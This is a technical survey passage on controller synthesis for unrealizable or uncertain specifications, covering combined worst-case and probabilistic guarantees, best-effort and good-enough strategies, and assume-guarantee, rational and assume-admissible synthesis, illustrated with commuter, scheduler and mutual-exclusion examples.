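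Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, illustrate this with a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. Driving is fastest on average but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic, which happens one time in ten. The train takes 37 minutes if there is no delay, but each time the commuter tries to catch it, there is a 0.1 probability that it doesn't come and they must wait three minutes before trying again.

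| Plan | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 min | 71 min |
| Bicycle | 45 min | 45 min |
| Train, waiting as long as necessary | about 37.3 min | no limit |
| Train, but back home for the bicycle after three waits | about 37.3 min | 58 min |

The last plan is the best one that respects the limit. The algorithm finds it in three steps:

1. Add the time used so far to each state.
2. Remove every action that could lead to a violation of the limit, and repeat until nothing changes. This removes the car. It also removes a fourth wait, because two minutes to the station, twelve minutes of waiting, two minutes back and 45 minutes of cycling add up to 61.
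3. Treat the remaining model as an ordinary MDP and minimize the average time.

The hard limit barely raises the commuter's average travel time, because it is rare for all three waits to fail. It also protects against correlated delays. During a train strike, every wait fails, so a commuter who keeps waiting never arrives, while one who gives up after three waits arrives after 58 minutes. If one day in ten has a strike, the average rises to about 39.4 minutes, but the limit still holds. A wrong distribution therefore affects only the average, provided the game includes everything the environment can do.

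The combination is harder to solve than either requirement alone. For shortest-path problems like this one, a strategy without memory can optimize either the worst case or the average, and it can be found in polynomial time, but the combined problem is NP-hard. The algorithm above takes pseudo-polynomial time, so its running time grows with the value of the time limit, not just its number of digits. The strategy also needs memory, in this case to count the waits.

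Bruyère and colleagues also study long-run average payoffs. For these payoffs, the combined problem is in NP ∩ coNP, like the worst-case problem alone, but infinite-memory strategies can achieve more than any finite-memory controller.

If the designer also wants probabilistic guarantees on strike days, they can use a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions. One of them is the real environment, but the system doesn't know which. In a variant of the commuting example, Randour and colleagues allow for a strike, a road accident, both or neither. They require the commuter to arrive with probability at least 0.95 within 40 minutes if there is no strike, 50 minutes if there is only a strike, and 75 minutes if there is a strike and an accident.

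Their strategy waits for the train at most twice, then returns home and takes the car. On the highway, it takes an exit after failing twice to move forward. If there is only a strike, it arrives within 50 minutes with probability at least 0.97. The strategy works because repeated failures are evidence about which environment is real. Similarly, a sender could switch to a backup link after two losses, because by then an outage is much more likely.

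### Requirements on every run and requirements with probability 1

Hard and soft requirements can also both be logical formulas. The system must then satisfy the hard formula surely (on every run) and the soft formula almost surely (with probability 1).

Handling random and adversarial uncertainty together can require a strategy with infinite memory. Suppose a sender has an endless series of messages and can send each by radio, which fails with probability 0.1, or by a courier who always succeeds. The sender must deliver infinitely many messages in every possible run and, with probability 1, use the courier only finitely often. If it calls the courier after a fixed number of failures, say three, each message goes by courier with probability 0.001, so over infinitely many messages the sender uses the courier infinitely often with probability 1.

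The sender can meet both requirements by trying the radio up to n times for the nth message before using the courier. The expected number of courier deliveries is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11, so with probability 1 the sender uses the courier only finitely many times. If the radio never works, the courier still delivers every message. But this strategy needs a counter that grows without limit. Doyen and Guha discuss a small MDP with the same structure, in which no finite-memory strategy is enough.

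*Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) shows that the combined problem is coNP-complete for stochastic games with parity conditions. The earlier algorithm went through all memoryless strategies of the adversary and did not construct a strategy for the system. Doyen and Guha give an algorithm that constructs one. They also show that the problem takes polynomial time if both conditions use a fixed number of priorities, and that finite memory is enough if the almost-sure condition only requires some event to happen infinitely often. Writing the almost-sure condition in this form therefore helps a designer who needs a finite controller.

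Another option is to require the soft condition with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε > 0 the designer chooses. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) studies this for average payoffs over windows of bounded length. For the soft condition alone, this requirement is equivalent to requiring probability 1 in an MDP. With a hard condition as well, it can be achievable when probability 1 is not, but the memory needed can grow exponentially with the number of states.

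With more complicated combinations, it can happen that neither player has a winning strategy, in which case the game is not determined. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, 2026) considers requirements that the system reach or avoid certain states, either almost surely or with positive probability. Games in which the system must meet several such requirements at once are determined, but games with arbitrary Boolean combinations of them are not always. A solver may then have no counterstrategy to show the designer when the specification is unrealizable.

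A hard rule can also leave the system without a best strategy. Yamauchi and Tei (2026), in *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints*, describe a game where each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, but the system must not keep trying forever. Stopping after N attempts gives a success probability of 1 − 2⁻ᴺ, so one more attempt always improves the result, and no strategy reaches 1. They also prove that, for a broad class of hard and soft conditions, checking whether a finite controller can meet a given target is coNP-complete. Checking whether any finite controller attains the optimum is P^NP-complete, which is probably harder. Specifying a target is therefore better than asking for the optimum. In the message example with independent losses at a rate of 0.1, three attempts are enough for a target of 0.999 and four for 0.9999.

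## Choosing a strategy when none is certain to win

When a specification is unrealizable, the designer can add an assumption, change a guarantee or attach probabilities to the environment's moves. Each repair requires some knowledge of the environment. A designer without that knowledge can keep the specification and look for the best strategy, even though none is guaranteed to satisfy it.

The formula GF(o ∧ X i), with input i and output o, requires that, infinitely often, o is on at one step and i is on at the next. No system can guarantee this, because the environment can keep i off forever. But some strategies are still better than others. A system that never turns o on fails against every environment. A system that always keeps o on fails only if i is on just finitely often, and every other system would also fail on such inputs.

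### Dominance and admissible strategies

A strategy s dominates a strategy t if s satisfies the specification against every environment strategy for which t does. The dominance is strict if s also succeeds against at least one environment strategy that defeats t. In the example, keeping o on forever strictly dominates never turning it on.

A strategy is admissible, or "best-effort" in planning research, if no other strategy strictly dominates it. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) traces the idea from game theory to Berwanger's 2007 work, which pioneered the study of dominance in games on graphs. Faella argued in 2009 that admissible strategies are a reasonable choice when the environment may not be hostile.

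Admissibility is a weaker property than it sounds. A system that keeps o on is admissible, but so is one that turns o on only at every second step, even though it seems worse. An environment strategy can react to the outputs, for example by turning i on at every step until o has been on for two steps in a row, and then keeping i off forever. The alternating system succeeds against this environment, while the system that keeps o on fails.

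### Playing to win, and otherwise hoping for help

Faella's construction combines two ways of playing on the same game graph:

1. Where the system can force a win, it follows a winning strategy.
2. Where it can't, but the two players could satisfy the specification by cooperating, the system plays its half of a joint plan.
3. Where even cooperation would fail, it may do anything.

The system chooses its move based only on the current position, so it doesn't matter whether the environment has followed the plan so far. If the environment makes a move that lets the system force a win, the system switches to a winning strategy and no longer depends on the environment's cooperation.

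In the four-state cancel game from the section on GR(1), the environment wins from every state if there is no assumption, so the system uses a joint plan throughout. In this plan, the environment turns cancel off. The system's half is the same controller that the GR(1) algorithm computed from the assumption GF ¬cancel, but here the designer didn't have to find that assumption.

Aminof and colleagues describe best-effort strategies by giving each finite history one of three values. A history is winning if some strategy satisfies the specification from there against every environment. It is losing if no continuation can satisfy the specification. Otherwise it is pending, and success depends on how the environment behaves. A strategy is best-effort if and only if it achieves the best possible value from every history it can produce. This means it must satisfy the specification against every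 environment from a winning history, and against at least one from a pending history.

*LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot that builds an arch from blocks while a person in the same workspace can move them. The person can always take the arch apart, so no plan is certain to work. But the person may cooperate, or make mistakes because of a lack of training. A best-effort robot keeps making moves that leave it a chance of finishing the arch.

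The values also show that the definition can require very little. For GF(o ∧ X i), every history is pending, because the environment can keep i on forever or off forever from any point. A system that turns o on only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would succeed if i stayed on, so it is best-effort even though it misses almost every chance to satisfy o ∧ X i.

Unlike a winning strategy, a best-effort strategy always exists. De Giacomo and colleagues prove this by starting with any strategy and looking for a history from which it achieves less than the best value. They switch to a better strategy from that history onwards, and repeat. A switch never lowers the value achieved from an earlier history, and the strategy reached in the limit achieves the best value everywhere.

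If the specification is realizable, the empty history is winning, so every best-effort strategy is a winning strategy. A designer can therefore ask for a best-effort strategy without first checking realizability.

### Keeping the assumption out of the goal

A designer who knows something about the environment can still use an assumption E. Aminof and colleagues require that the environment can guarantee E whatever the system does, and they compare strategies for a goal φ only against environment strategies that guarantee E. Seeking a best-effort strategy for E → φ against all environments does not give an equivalent result. In ordinary synthesis, the designer can make this replacement and ask for a strategy that wins E → φ against every environment.

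Their example is the Star Wars droid C-3PO, whose captors make him load boxes onto a ship. He can load 30 kilograms per step, and new boxes may arrive at any time. Under the assumption, the captors dismantle him if the ship has to leave before he finishes, or if he stops loading while boxes are waiting. Otherwise he is safe, and if he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. His goal is to avoid being dismantled until he is rescued. No strategy guarantees this, but a best-effort strategy keeps loading, because stopping while boxes are waiting guarantees that he is dismantled.

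Now suppose the solver looks for a best-effort strategy for the implication E → φ. One possible environment starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If C-3PO loads nothing in the first step, the environment does nothing in response, which breaks the assumption and makes the implication true. If he starts loading, the environment announces the ship's departure and has him dismantled. Loading nothing at first succeeds against this environment and loading fails, so no strategy that loads in the first step can dominate one that doesn't. The solver could then return a strategy that satisfies the implication on some runs but never reaches the goal on a run that satisfies the assumption. This is another form of the vacuous guarantee described in the earlier sections.

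The correct algorithm solves three games on one graph, built from automata for ¬E, E → φ and E ∧ φ:

1. Find the positions from which the system can win E → φ, and a strategy that does so.
2. Find the positions from which the environment can keep E.
3. Restrict the environment to moves that stay within those positions, and find a joint plan that satisfies E ∧ φ.
4. Follow the strategy from step 1 where it wins, and the plan from step 3 elsewhere.

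The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL, the same as ordinary synthesis. An earlier method, which expressed the problem in a logic for reasoning about strategies, gave a quadruply exponential upper bound on time.

### Best-effort solvers in practice

The implementations so far use LTLf, which has the same operators as LTL but whose formulas describe finite sequences. The system succeeds once some finite prefix of the run satisfies the formula. The solver then needs only ordinary finite automata and reachability games, and it can solve these games in time linear in the size of the graph. Building the automata can still take doubly exponential time.

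*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) compares three versions of the algorithm in a tool called BeSyft. The first translates the three formulas ¬E, E → φ and E ∧ φ into automata separately. The second translates only E and φ, derives the three automata from these and minimizes them. The third also translates only E and φ, but uses the unminimized product of their automata as the graph for all three games.

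The test was a game with an n-bit counter. At each step, the environment may request an increment, which the system grants or ignores. The goal is to set every bit to 1, and the environment is assumed to make at least K requests in a row. The test set had 100 combinations of n and K, each up to 10. No version solved a counter with more than eight bits within 1,000 seconds. At eight bits, the first two versions timed out once K reached 8, while the third solved every case and was faster by orders of magnitude.

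In the third version, translating the formulas took most of the time, and the cooperative game took less than 10%. On some instances, best-effort synthesis was faster than ordinary synthesis. This is good evidence that best-effort synthesis takes little extra time on this game, but it comes from one family of benchmarks. If the counter starts at zero, it needs 255 increments to set all eight bits, so none of the eight-bit instances is realizable. An ordinary solver would have returned no controller on those instances.

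Planning problems usually combine a short goal with a large description of the world. Translating that description into a formula and then into an automaton is wasteful, so the planning paper builds the game graph directly from the description. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal but only EXPTIME-complete in the size of the description. De Giacomo and colleagues report that this approach scales much better than translating the description into a formula, and that it has a small overhead compared with looking for a plan that is certain to work.

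### Hopeful inputs and good-enough systems

A best-effort system for GF(o ∧ X i) may waste nearly all its chances because the definition allows the environment to react to each output. *Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) instead judges a system on fixed input sequences. An input sequence is hopeful if it satisfies the specification when combined with some output sequence. A system is good-enough if it satisfies the specification on every hopeful input sequence.

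For GF(o ∧ X i), the hopeful sequences are those where i comes on infinitely often. The system that keeps o on satisfies the formula on all of them, so it is good-enough. The alternating system is not good-enough, because i might come on only immediately after steps where o is off.

A good-enough system can exist even where the specification seems to require foresight. Almagor and Kupferman give the formula GF(q ∧ X p) ∧ GF(¬q ∧ X ¬p), with input p and output q. The system must correctly predict infinitely often that p will be on at the next step, and infinitely often that it will be off. An input sequence is hopeful if p is both on and off infinitely often. The system can set q to the opposite of the current p, which predicts a change at every step. Most of these predictions may be wrong, but the prediction is right whenever p changes, and on a hopeful sequence p changes infinitely often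 in both directions.

Damm and Finkbeiner had defined nearly the same idea in 2011 under the name "remorsefree dominance". *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness* (Finkbeiner and Passing, 2022) defines a strategy as dominant if it satisfies the specification on every input sequence on which some other strategy does. This is equivalent to being good-enough. Every hopeful input sequence has a suitable output sequence, which a strategy could play without looking at the inputs. A dominant strategy must do at least as well as that strategy, so it must succeed on the hopeful sequence too.

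### Computing a good-enough system

Almagor and Kupferman reduce the problem to ordinary synthesis for the formula

(∃O. ψ) → ψ,

where ψ is the specification and ∃O means "for some choice of all the outputs". The left side depends only on the inputs, and holds exactly when the input sequence is hopeful. In this implication, the system can't make the left side false, because no output affects it. The designer therefore gets an implicit assumption that the controller cannot exploit.

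The quantifier could add another exponential to the running time. To avoid this, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the failing runs, which violate ψ even though their input sequence is hopeful. This automaton can guess the outputs that would have worked, so it needs only exponentially many states. The solver then looks for a system that produces no failing runs. The total time is doubly exponential, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like best-effort synthesis.

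The running times differ if the specification is already a deterministic parity automaton. Without an assumption, Faella's construction only has to solve one parity game and one cooperative game on that automaton, and the cooperative game takes polynomial time. For a good-enough system, the position in the automaton shows whether the outputs so far can still lead to success, but not whether different outputs would have done so on the same inputs. Guessing those outputs makes the automaton nondeterministic, so Almagor and Kupferman's method takes exponential time.

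If no good-enough system exists, the environment has a counterstrategy that, against any given system, produces a hopeful input sequence on which that system fails. The designer can therefore still inspect the cause.

### An output that must match the next input

Without an environment assumption, every good-enough system is also best-effort. From a winning history, every continuation of the inputs is hopeful, so a good-enough system satisfies the specification on all of them. From a pending history, at least one continuation is hopeful, and the system satisfies the specification on that one.

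The alternating system is a counterexample to the converse. The formula G(q ↔ X p) from the first section, which requires each output q to match the next input p, is a clearer example of the difference between the two notions.

- Every input sequence is hopeful, which is what the first section called universal satisfiability.
- No good-enough system exists. Since every sequence is hopeful, a good-enough system would have to win outright, but the formula is unrealizable.
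- Every strategy is best-effort. As long as all the outputs have matched, the history is pending, and whatever the system does next, the environment could still match it forever. After the first mismatch the history is losing, and all strategies are equally bad.

A best-effort solver can therefore return any controller for this formula, so calling the result "best-effort" doesn't distinguish it from any other controller. A good-enough solver returns "no", so the designer at least learns that success depends on lucky guesses.

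### Why the reduction fails on finite runs

*Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (Li, Turrini and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula (∃O. ψ) → ψ gives wrong results in LTLf. Its example is F i ∧ F o, which requires the input i and the output o each to be true at some point. A good-enough system can keep o true throughout.

A system could instead turn o on if i is on at the first step, and otherwise never turn it on. If i is off at the first step, no choice of o satisfies the formula on the run of length one, so the left side of the implication is false and the implication is true. In LTLf one satisfying finite run is enough, so the solver counts this as success. But i may come on at the second step, which makes the input sequence hopeful, and the system still never turns o on.

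The error arises because an input sequence that isn't hopeful yet can become so later. Li and colleagues therefore define success on the infinite run. A run succeeds if some finite part of it satisfies the specification, or if the inputs never reach a point where any outputs could have satisfied it. A solver can express this as a Büchi game, still built from automata on finite words. The problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete.

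They added this method to the tool LISA and compared it with a version of ltlsynt they had modified to solve the same problem through LTL. The 1,911 benchmarks came from SYNTCOMP and an earlier paper, and each tool had ten minutes per benchmark.

| Result | LISA | Modified ltlsynt |
|---|---|---|
| Good-enough system found | 1,840 | 1,123 |
| No such system exists | 49 | 18 |
| Out of time or memory | 13 | 343 |
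| Other failure | 9 | 427 |

More than half of ltlsynt's failures had causes other than time and memory, so the number of solved cases overstates the new method's advantage. LISA was also much faster on almost all benchmarks. The count behind the high share of good-enough systems includes realizable specifications, so that share is not a success rate for unrealizable ones.

### What the system owes after an unavoidable failure

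Suppose an arbiter for two clients must grant every bus request in the step it arrives, but must never grant both clients at once. If both request the bus in the same step, the specification fails whatever the arbiter does. From then on, the history is losing and the input sequence is hopeless, so a best-effort or good-enough arbiter may ignore all later requests or grant both clients forever.

Almagor and Kupferman let the designer divide the specification into a strong part, which must hold on every input sequence, and a weak part, which must hold on every sequence that is hopeful for it. Here mutual exclusion would be the strong part. If the weak part contains only the rule about immediate grants, two simultaneous requests are still hopeful, because granting both would satisfy that rule. The strong part forbids granting both, so no system meets both requirements. The designer can fix this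 by repeating mutual exclusion in the weak part. After two simultaneous requests, the arbiter must then still avoid granting both requests at once, but it no longer has to grant anything.

A finer method grades how well a run satisfies the specification. Almagor and Kupferman use LTL[F], an extension of LTL in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1. In their example, a car should accelerate for two steps when the road is safe, and brake for two steps when it detects an obstacle. It can't do both at once. Accelerating only at the first step is worth 2/3, and only at the second step 1/3. Braking only at the first step is worth 3/4, and only at the second step 1/4. A run's value is the lowest value of any response in it.

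| Signals | Best response | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Well separated | Respond fully to each | 1 |
| Obstacle, then safe road one step later | Brake once, then accelerate twice | 3/4 |
| Safe road, then obstacle one step later | Accelerate once, then brake twice | 2/3 |
| Both at the same step | Brake once, then accelerate once | 1/3 |

A good-enough car must achieve the best value that its input sequence allows. Since only the lowest value counts, a car that has received both signals at once may respond just as poorly to every later signal. Grading therefore limits how poorly the system can respond after a failure, but it doesn't make the system respond as well as it could.

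The designer can also set a threshold and require the system to reach it only on input sequences where that is possible. Lowering the threshold may make a solvable problem unsolvable, because more input sequences then count as hopeful.

Another option is to score the system by the ratio of the value it achieved to the best value it could have achieved. If a cleaning robot finds four of ten rooms open and cleans three of them, it has cleaned 30% of the rooms but 75% of those it could reach. Maximizing this ratio in the worst case gives the system with the best competitive ratio, the usual measure for algorithms that must act without knowing future inputs. All these versions can be solved in doubly exponential time.

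### When the input probabilities are known

If a good-enough system exists, it also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification, for every probability distribution over the input sequences. It succeeds on every sequence on which any system could succeed, so no other system can have a higher probability of success. This result assumes that the inputs don't depend on the outputs. If the environment reacts to the system, a different system might make the input sequences on which success is possible more likely.

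Probabilities become useful when no good-enough system exists. For example, the formula q ↔ X p requires the first value of the output q to match the second value of the input p. Every strategy is best-effort, but none is good-enough. If the second input is on with probability 0.9, turning q on at the first step satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, while leaving it off satisfies the formula with probability 0.1.

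Almagor and Kupferman define two measures for graded specifications. One scores the result on each input sequence against the best value possible for that sequence, then averages over all sequences. The other leaves out input sequences for which no output can reach a chosen value, and averages over the rest. A system that maximizes either measure can be found in doubly exponential time.

### Telling the user whether it worked

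The user of a good-enough system doesn't know whether it will satisfy its specification. Almagor and Kupferman propose monitors that raise a flag when the answer becomes certain. A green flag means the rest of the specification has become realizable, so the system will satisfy it whatever happens next. A red flag means the system can no longer satisfy the specification.

Detecting the green condition normally requires solving a game. For a good-enough system, we only need to check whether every continuation of the inputs is hopeful, which is much simpler. A good-enough system also reaches a green state whenever some outputs could have led to one on the same inputs.

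However, the monitors may never raise a flag. For GF(o ∧ X i), the environment can always stop turning i on and can always start again, so neither flag is ever raised.

### Several components that each do their best

Dominant strategies are useful for systems with several components, because a single component rarely has a winning strategy of its own. Damm and Finkbeiner proved that, for safety properties, dominant strategies for the components combine into a dominant strategy for the whole system. The combined strategy may not be dominant for liveness properties.

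Finkbeiner and Passing give an example with two processes that must each eventually send a message. Each process has a dominant strategy of waiting until the other has sent its message and then sending its own. If the other process never sends, the specification fails anyway, so waiting does not make the outcome worse. But if both processes wait, neither ever sends a message, although together they could easily have met the specification.

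Their remedy is delay-dominance, which also compares how quickly strategies make progress. Roughly, whenever a delay-dominant strategy takes a step without progress, every alternative must eventually take such a step too. A process that sends immediately therefore beats one that waits. Every delay-dominant strategy is dominant, and for many safety and liveness specifications these strategies can be combined. Whether a strategy is delay-dominant depends on the automaton chosen for the specification. Some realizable specifications have no delay-dominant strategy, though Finkbeiner and Passing say this is rare in practice. Finding a delay-dominant strategy takes at most doubly exponential time.

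### What each label promises

| Label | When such a strategy exists | What the user can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | Only if the specification is realizable | Every run satisfies the specification |
| Good-enough, or dominant | For some unrealizable specifications and all realizable ones | The specification holds on every input sequence for which some outputs would have satisfied it |
| Best-effort, or admissible | Always | The system never gives up a certain win, and never makes success impossible while it could have kept it possible |

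Of these labels, only "winning" excludes an unsatisfiable specification. For the contradiction g ∧ ¬g, no input sequence is hopeful and every history is losing, so every system is both good-enough and best-effort. A satisfiability check rules this case out.

A more serious objection is that "best-effort" puts no limit on risk. Suppose a robot has to pick up a block from a table and can either grip it or push it towards its other hand. A failed grip leaves the block where it was, but a failed push knocks it off the table, permanently out of reach. If a grip succeeds with probability 0.5 and a push with probability 0.1, a robot that keeps gripping will eventually succeed with probability 1, while a robot that pushes first loses the block nine times out of ten.

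Both strategies are best-effort. The logical specification omits the probabilities and allows an environment in which the push works and gripping never does, so gripping doesn't dominate pushing. A solver that looks for the shortest joint plan ranks them equally, since either could succeed in a single step.

The designer can exclude the push by assuming that gripping eventually succeeds if the robot keeps trying. Gripping is then a winning strategy under the assumption, so every best-effort strategy must also win under it. This rules out pushing first, which might not win. If the designer can't defend that assumption but considers a fallen block unacceptable, "never knock a block off the table" belongs in a strong part of the specification that must hold against every environment. Other designers rank several goals in tiers or use assume-admissible synthesis, which assumes that the environment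 plays an admissible strategy for its own goal. Calculating how likely the robot is to fail requires a model with probabilities.

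## Assuming that the environment has goals of its own

Best-effort and good-enough strategies require no assumptions about the environment's goals, but a designer often knows what those goals are. A server's clients, for example, are programs with their own jobs to do. A hostile environment would give up any goal of its own to make the system fail, and a helpful one would do whatever the system needs. Parties that pursue their own goals fall between these extremes, since they harm the system only if doing so serves those goals or does not interfere with them.

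Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig (2009), in *Rational Synthesis*, give the example of a network with two agents. Each agent's goal is to download infinitely often, but it can download only while the other uploads, and neither gains anything by uploading. Agent 0 can't guarantee its downloads, because Agent 1 may never upload. But suppose Agent 0 uploads at the first step and then copies what Agent 1 did one step earlier. Agent 1 can now download infinitely often only if it also uploads infinitely often. So as long as Agent 1 pursues its own goal, Agent 0 reaches its goal too.

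Three methods turn "pursues its own goal" into a precise assumption.

### Assume-guarantee synthesis

Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007), in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis*, construct two processes together, with goals φ1 and φ2. A solution has to meet three conditions:

- Process 1 satisfies φ2 → φ1, whatever process 2 does.
- Process 2 satisfies φ1 → φ2, whatever process 1 does.
- Together, the two processes satisfy both φ1 and φ2.

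With only the first two conditions, each process could satisfy its implication by making the other fail. The third condition prevents this when both run as designed. A solution corresponds to a secure equilibrium of a game in which each player's first priority is to reach its own goal and its second is to make the other fail. A player harmed by the other's deviation can retaliate by making the deviator fail too.

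Chatterjee and Henzinger apply this to mutual exclusion. Two processes share a critical section that only one may occupy at a time, and each process that asks to enter must eventually do so. A fair scheduler decides which process runs next. To ask, a process raises its flag and sets a shared variable "turn" to the other's number. It then waits at a guard, which the solver chooses from eight candidates.

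If the processes cooperate fully, the solver may return a pair that take strict turns entering the critical section, so process 1 waits forever if process 2 stops requesting entry. If each process has to succeed against an arbitrary opponent, there is no solution, because the opponent can enter while the section is occupied. Assume-guarantee synthesis lets each process rely on the other not to do this, because it would violate the other's own goal. The only one of the eight guards that then works for process 1 is to wait while process 2's flag is up and turn is 2. The result is Peterson's protocol, a well-known mutual exclusion algorithm.

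### Rational synthesis

Fisman and colleagues start from LTL goals for the system and for each agent in its environment. The solver returns a system and a suggested strategy for each agent. The resulting run must satisfy the system's goal, and the suggested strategies must form an equilibrium once the system is fixed. They consider three kinds:

- **Dominant strategies:** each agent's strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other agents do.
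- **Nash equilibrium:** no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.
- **Subgame-perfect equilibrium:** the same holds after every possible history, including those that follow a deviation.

A Nash equilibrium may depend on threats that nobody would carry out. In the ultimatum game, player 1 proposes how to split a sum, and player 2 either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The strategies "keep everything" for player 1 and "reject every offer" for player 2 form a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 did offer something, player 2 would lose by rejecting it, so player 1 has no reason to believe the threat. Subgame-perfect equilibria exclude such threats.

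This cooperative version of rational synthesis makes sense if the agents receive the suggested strategies and expect each other to follow them. Fisman and colleagues compare the strategies to a published standard. A programmer who implements the standard expects other programs to follow it too, and has no reason to deviate if it is an equilibrium.

Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi introduced a non-cooperative version, in which the designer builds only the system and doesn't dictate the agents' strategies. The system's goal must hold in every equilibrium that the agents could reach. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) calls the cooperative version weak rational synthesis and the non-cooperative version strong rational synthesis.

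### Assume-admissible synthesis

In *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015) assume only that each party plays an admissible strategy, meaning one that no other strategy dominates with respect to that party's own goal. Each party needs an admissible strategy that achieves its goal against all admissible strategies of the others. If its own strategy didn't have to be admissible, two parties could each rely on the other to avoid a bad move, and both could fail when their strategies are played together.

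The algorithm classifies positions as winning, pending or losing, as in the previous section, but separately for each party. An admissible strategy never moves to a worse class. If its party stays in pending positions forever without reaching its goal, the play must keep returning to positions where another party could help. The algorithm then looks for a strategy that wins against opponents who use admissible strategies. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the method to parties that move simultaneously.

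### A scheduler and a driver

Brenguier and colleagues compare the methods using the example of a scheduler and a device driver. In each round, the driver may request task 1, task 2 or both, and the scheduler then starts at most one task. The scheduler must start task 1 in the same round as the request or the next one, and task 2 exactly one round after the request. The driver's goal is to request each task infinitely often without repeating a request before that task has started.

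Neither party can guarantee its goal. A driver that requests both tasks in every round defeats every scheduler, because task 2 then needs every round from the second one on. A scheduler that never starts a task defeats every driver, because the driver may not repeat its first requests. Consider three pairs of strategies:

- **Flexible:** the scheduler starts task 2 when it is due, and task 1 in the first round that task 2 doesn't need. The driver requests one task, waits until it starts and then requests the other.
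- **Scripted:** the driver requests task 1, which the scheduler starts at once, and then task 2, which the scheduler starts a round later. They repeat this forever. If the driver deviates, the scheduler never starts another task. If the scheduler deviates, the driver requests both tasks in every round.
- **Idle:** the scheduler never starts a task, and the driver never requests one.

| Method | Flexible | Scripted | Idle |
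|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-guarantee | solution | solution | no |
| Cooperative rational (Nash) | solution | solution | solution |
| Non-cooperative rational (Nash), scheduler only | solution | solution | no |
| Assume-admissible | solution | no | no |

The flexible scheduler misses a deadline only if the driver requests tasks 1 and 2 in the same round after requesting task 2 in the previous round. The second request for task 2 then repeats one that is still waiting, which makes the driver's own goal impossible. An admissible driver never does this, so the scheduler succeeds against every admissible driver. This scheduler is also good-enough in the sense of the previous section, so a designer could have found it without knowing the driver's goal, but would need that goal to show that the scheduler will succeed.

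The scripted scheduler meets the assume-guarantee condition because any driver that deviates from the script fails its own goal, which makes the implication true. It also solves both versions of rational synthesis, since the driver can reach its goal only by following the script. But a driver that starts with task 2 is admissible, and the scripted scheduler would never serve it. Brenguier and colleagues object that such a solution makes little sense for an operating system, and a driver's programmer would have no reason to know the script.

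In the idle pair, the scheduler misses no deadline because the driver requests no tasks. The driver fails but can't do better against this scheduler, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The non-cooperative version excludes this scheduler. The driver fails whatever it does, so requesting a task is also an equilibrium strategy, and the scheduler then misses a deadline.

### What the designer must know, and what can be replaced

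| Method | What the designer assumes | Replacing another component | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume-guarantee | Both goals are known | Safe if the new component reaches its goal with the existing partner | Five ordinary games on one graph |
| Cooperative rational | Goals and rationality are common knowledge, and agents follow the suggested equilibrium | No guarantee, even if the new component reaches its goal | 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals |
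| Non-cooperative rational | Goals are known, and the agents reach some equilibrium | Safe if the agents' strategies still form an equilibrium | Depends on the equilibrium and the goals |
| Assume-admissible | Goals are known, and nobody plays a dominated strategy | Safe if the new strategy is admissible | P-complete for Büchi goals, PSPACE-complete for Muller goals |

Muller goals depend only on which states the run visits infinitely often. The complexity results aren't directly comparable, because the bound for LTL includes translating the formulas, while the bounds for assume-admissible synthesis apply to a given game graph. Rational synthesis is at least as hard as ordinary synthesis, since an agent whose goal is to make the system fail is a hostile environment. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) reports that non-cooperative rational synthesis with subgame-perfect equilibria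 is NP-hard and coNP-hard, and can be solved in at most doubly exponential time. Rational synthesis is undecidable for games with energy budgets.

Replacement matters most when separate teams build the components. Brenguier and colleagues prove that strategies from different assume-admissible solutions can be combined freely, so each team can choose its own without consulting the others. Assume-guarantee solutions don't have this property. If one team builds the scheduler for the script above and another builds a driver for a script that starts with task 2, each component treats the other as a deviator, and both fail.

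Assume-admissible synthesis also expects less reasoning from the other parties. Whether a party's strategy is admissible depends on the game and that party's own goal, so no party has to predict which strategies the others will choose. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy is a best response only to the particular strategies of the others.

### If the stated goals are wrong

Suppose the driver's real goal is only to request each task infinitely often, with no rule against repeats. The driver can then request both tasks in every round, reach its goal and make every scheduler fail. An equilibrium computed from the wrong goals does not rule this out.

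The assume-guarantee condition is less vulnerable because it covers any driver that keeps the stated rules, whatever its motives. A designer who is unsure whether the other party's goal is α or β can assume α ∨ β, since a controller for (α ∨ β) → φ works in both cases.

With two parties, an assume-admissible strategy gives almost the same protection. It can fail even though the other party reaches its stated goal, but only if that party gave up a guaranteed win at some point.

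In non-cooperative rational synthesis, replacing an agent's goal with α ∨ β isn't safe, because the system may leave β achievable and α impossible. An agent whose goal is β then behaves as expected, but an agent whose only goal is α fails whatever it does, so any behaviour is an equilibrium strategy for it. For the same reason, a threat to punish deviations stops working once the system has carried it out.

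Even if the environment's goals are stated correctly, assuming that it pursues them may not be enough for the system to meet its own. Bloem and colleagues describe a process 1 that must raise its output infinitely often, but never at two consecutive steps. Process 2 must copy this output one step later, and must never leave its own output off at two consecutive steps. Both succeed if process 1 raises its output at every second step. But process 1 would also meet its goal by raising its output at every third step, and process 2 would then fail.

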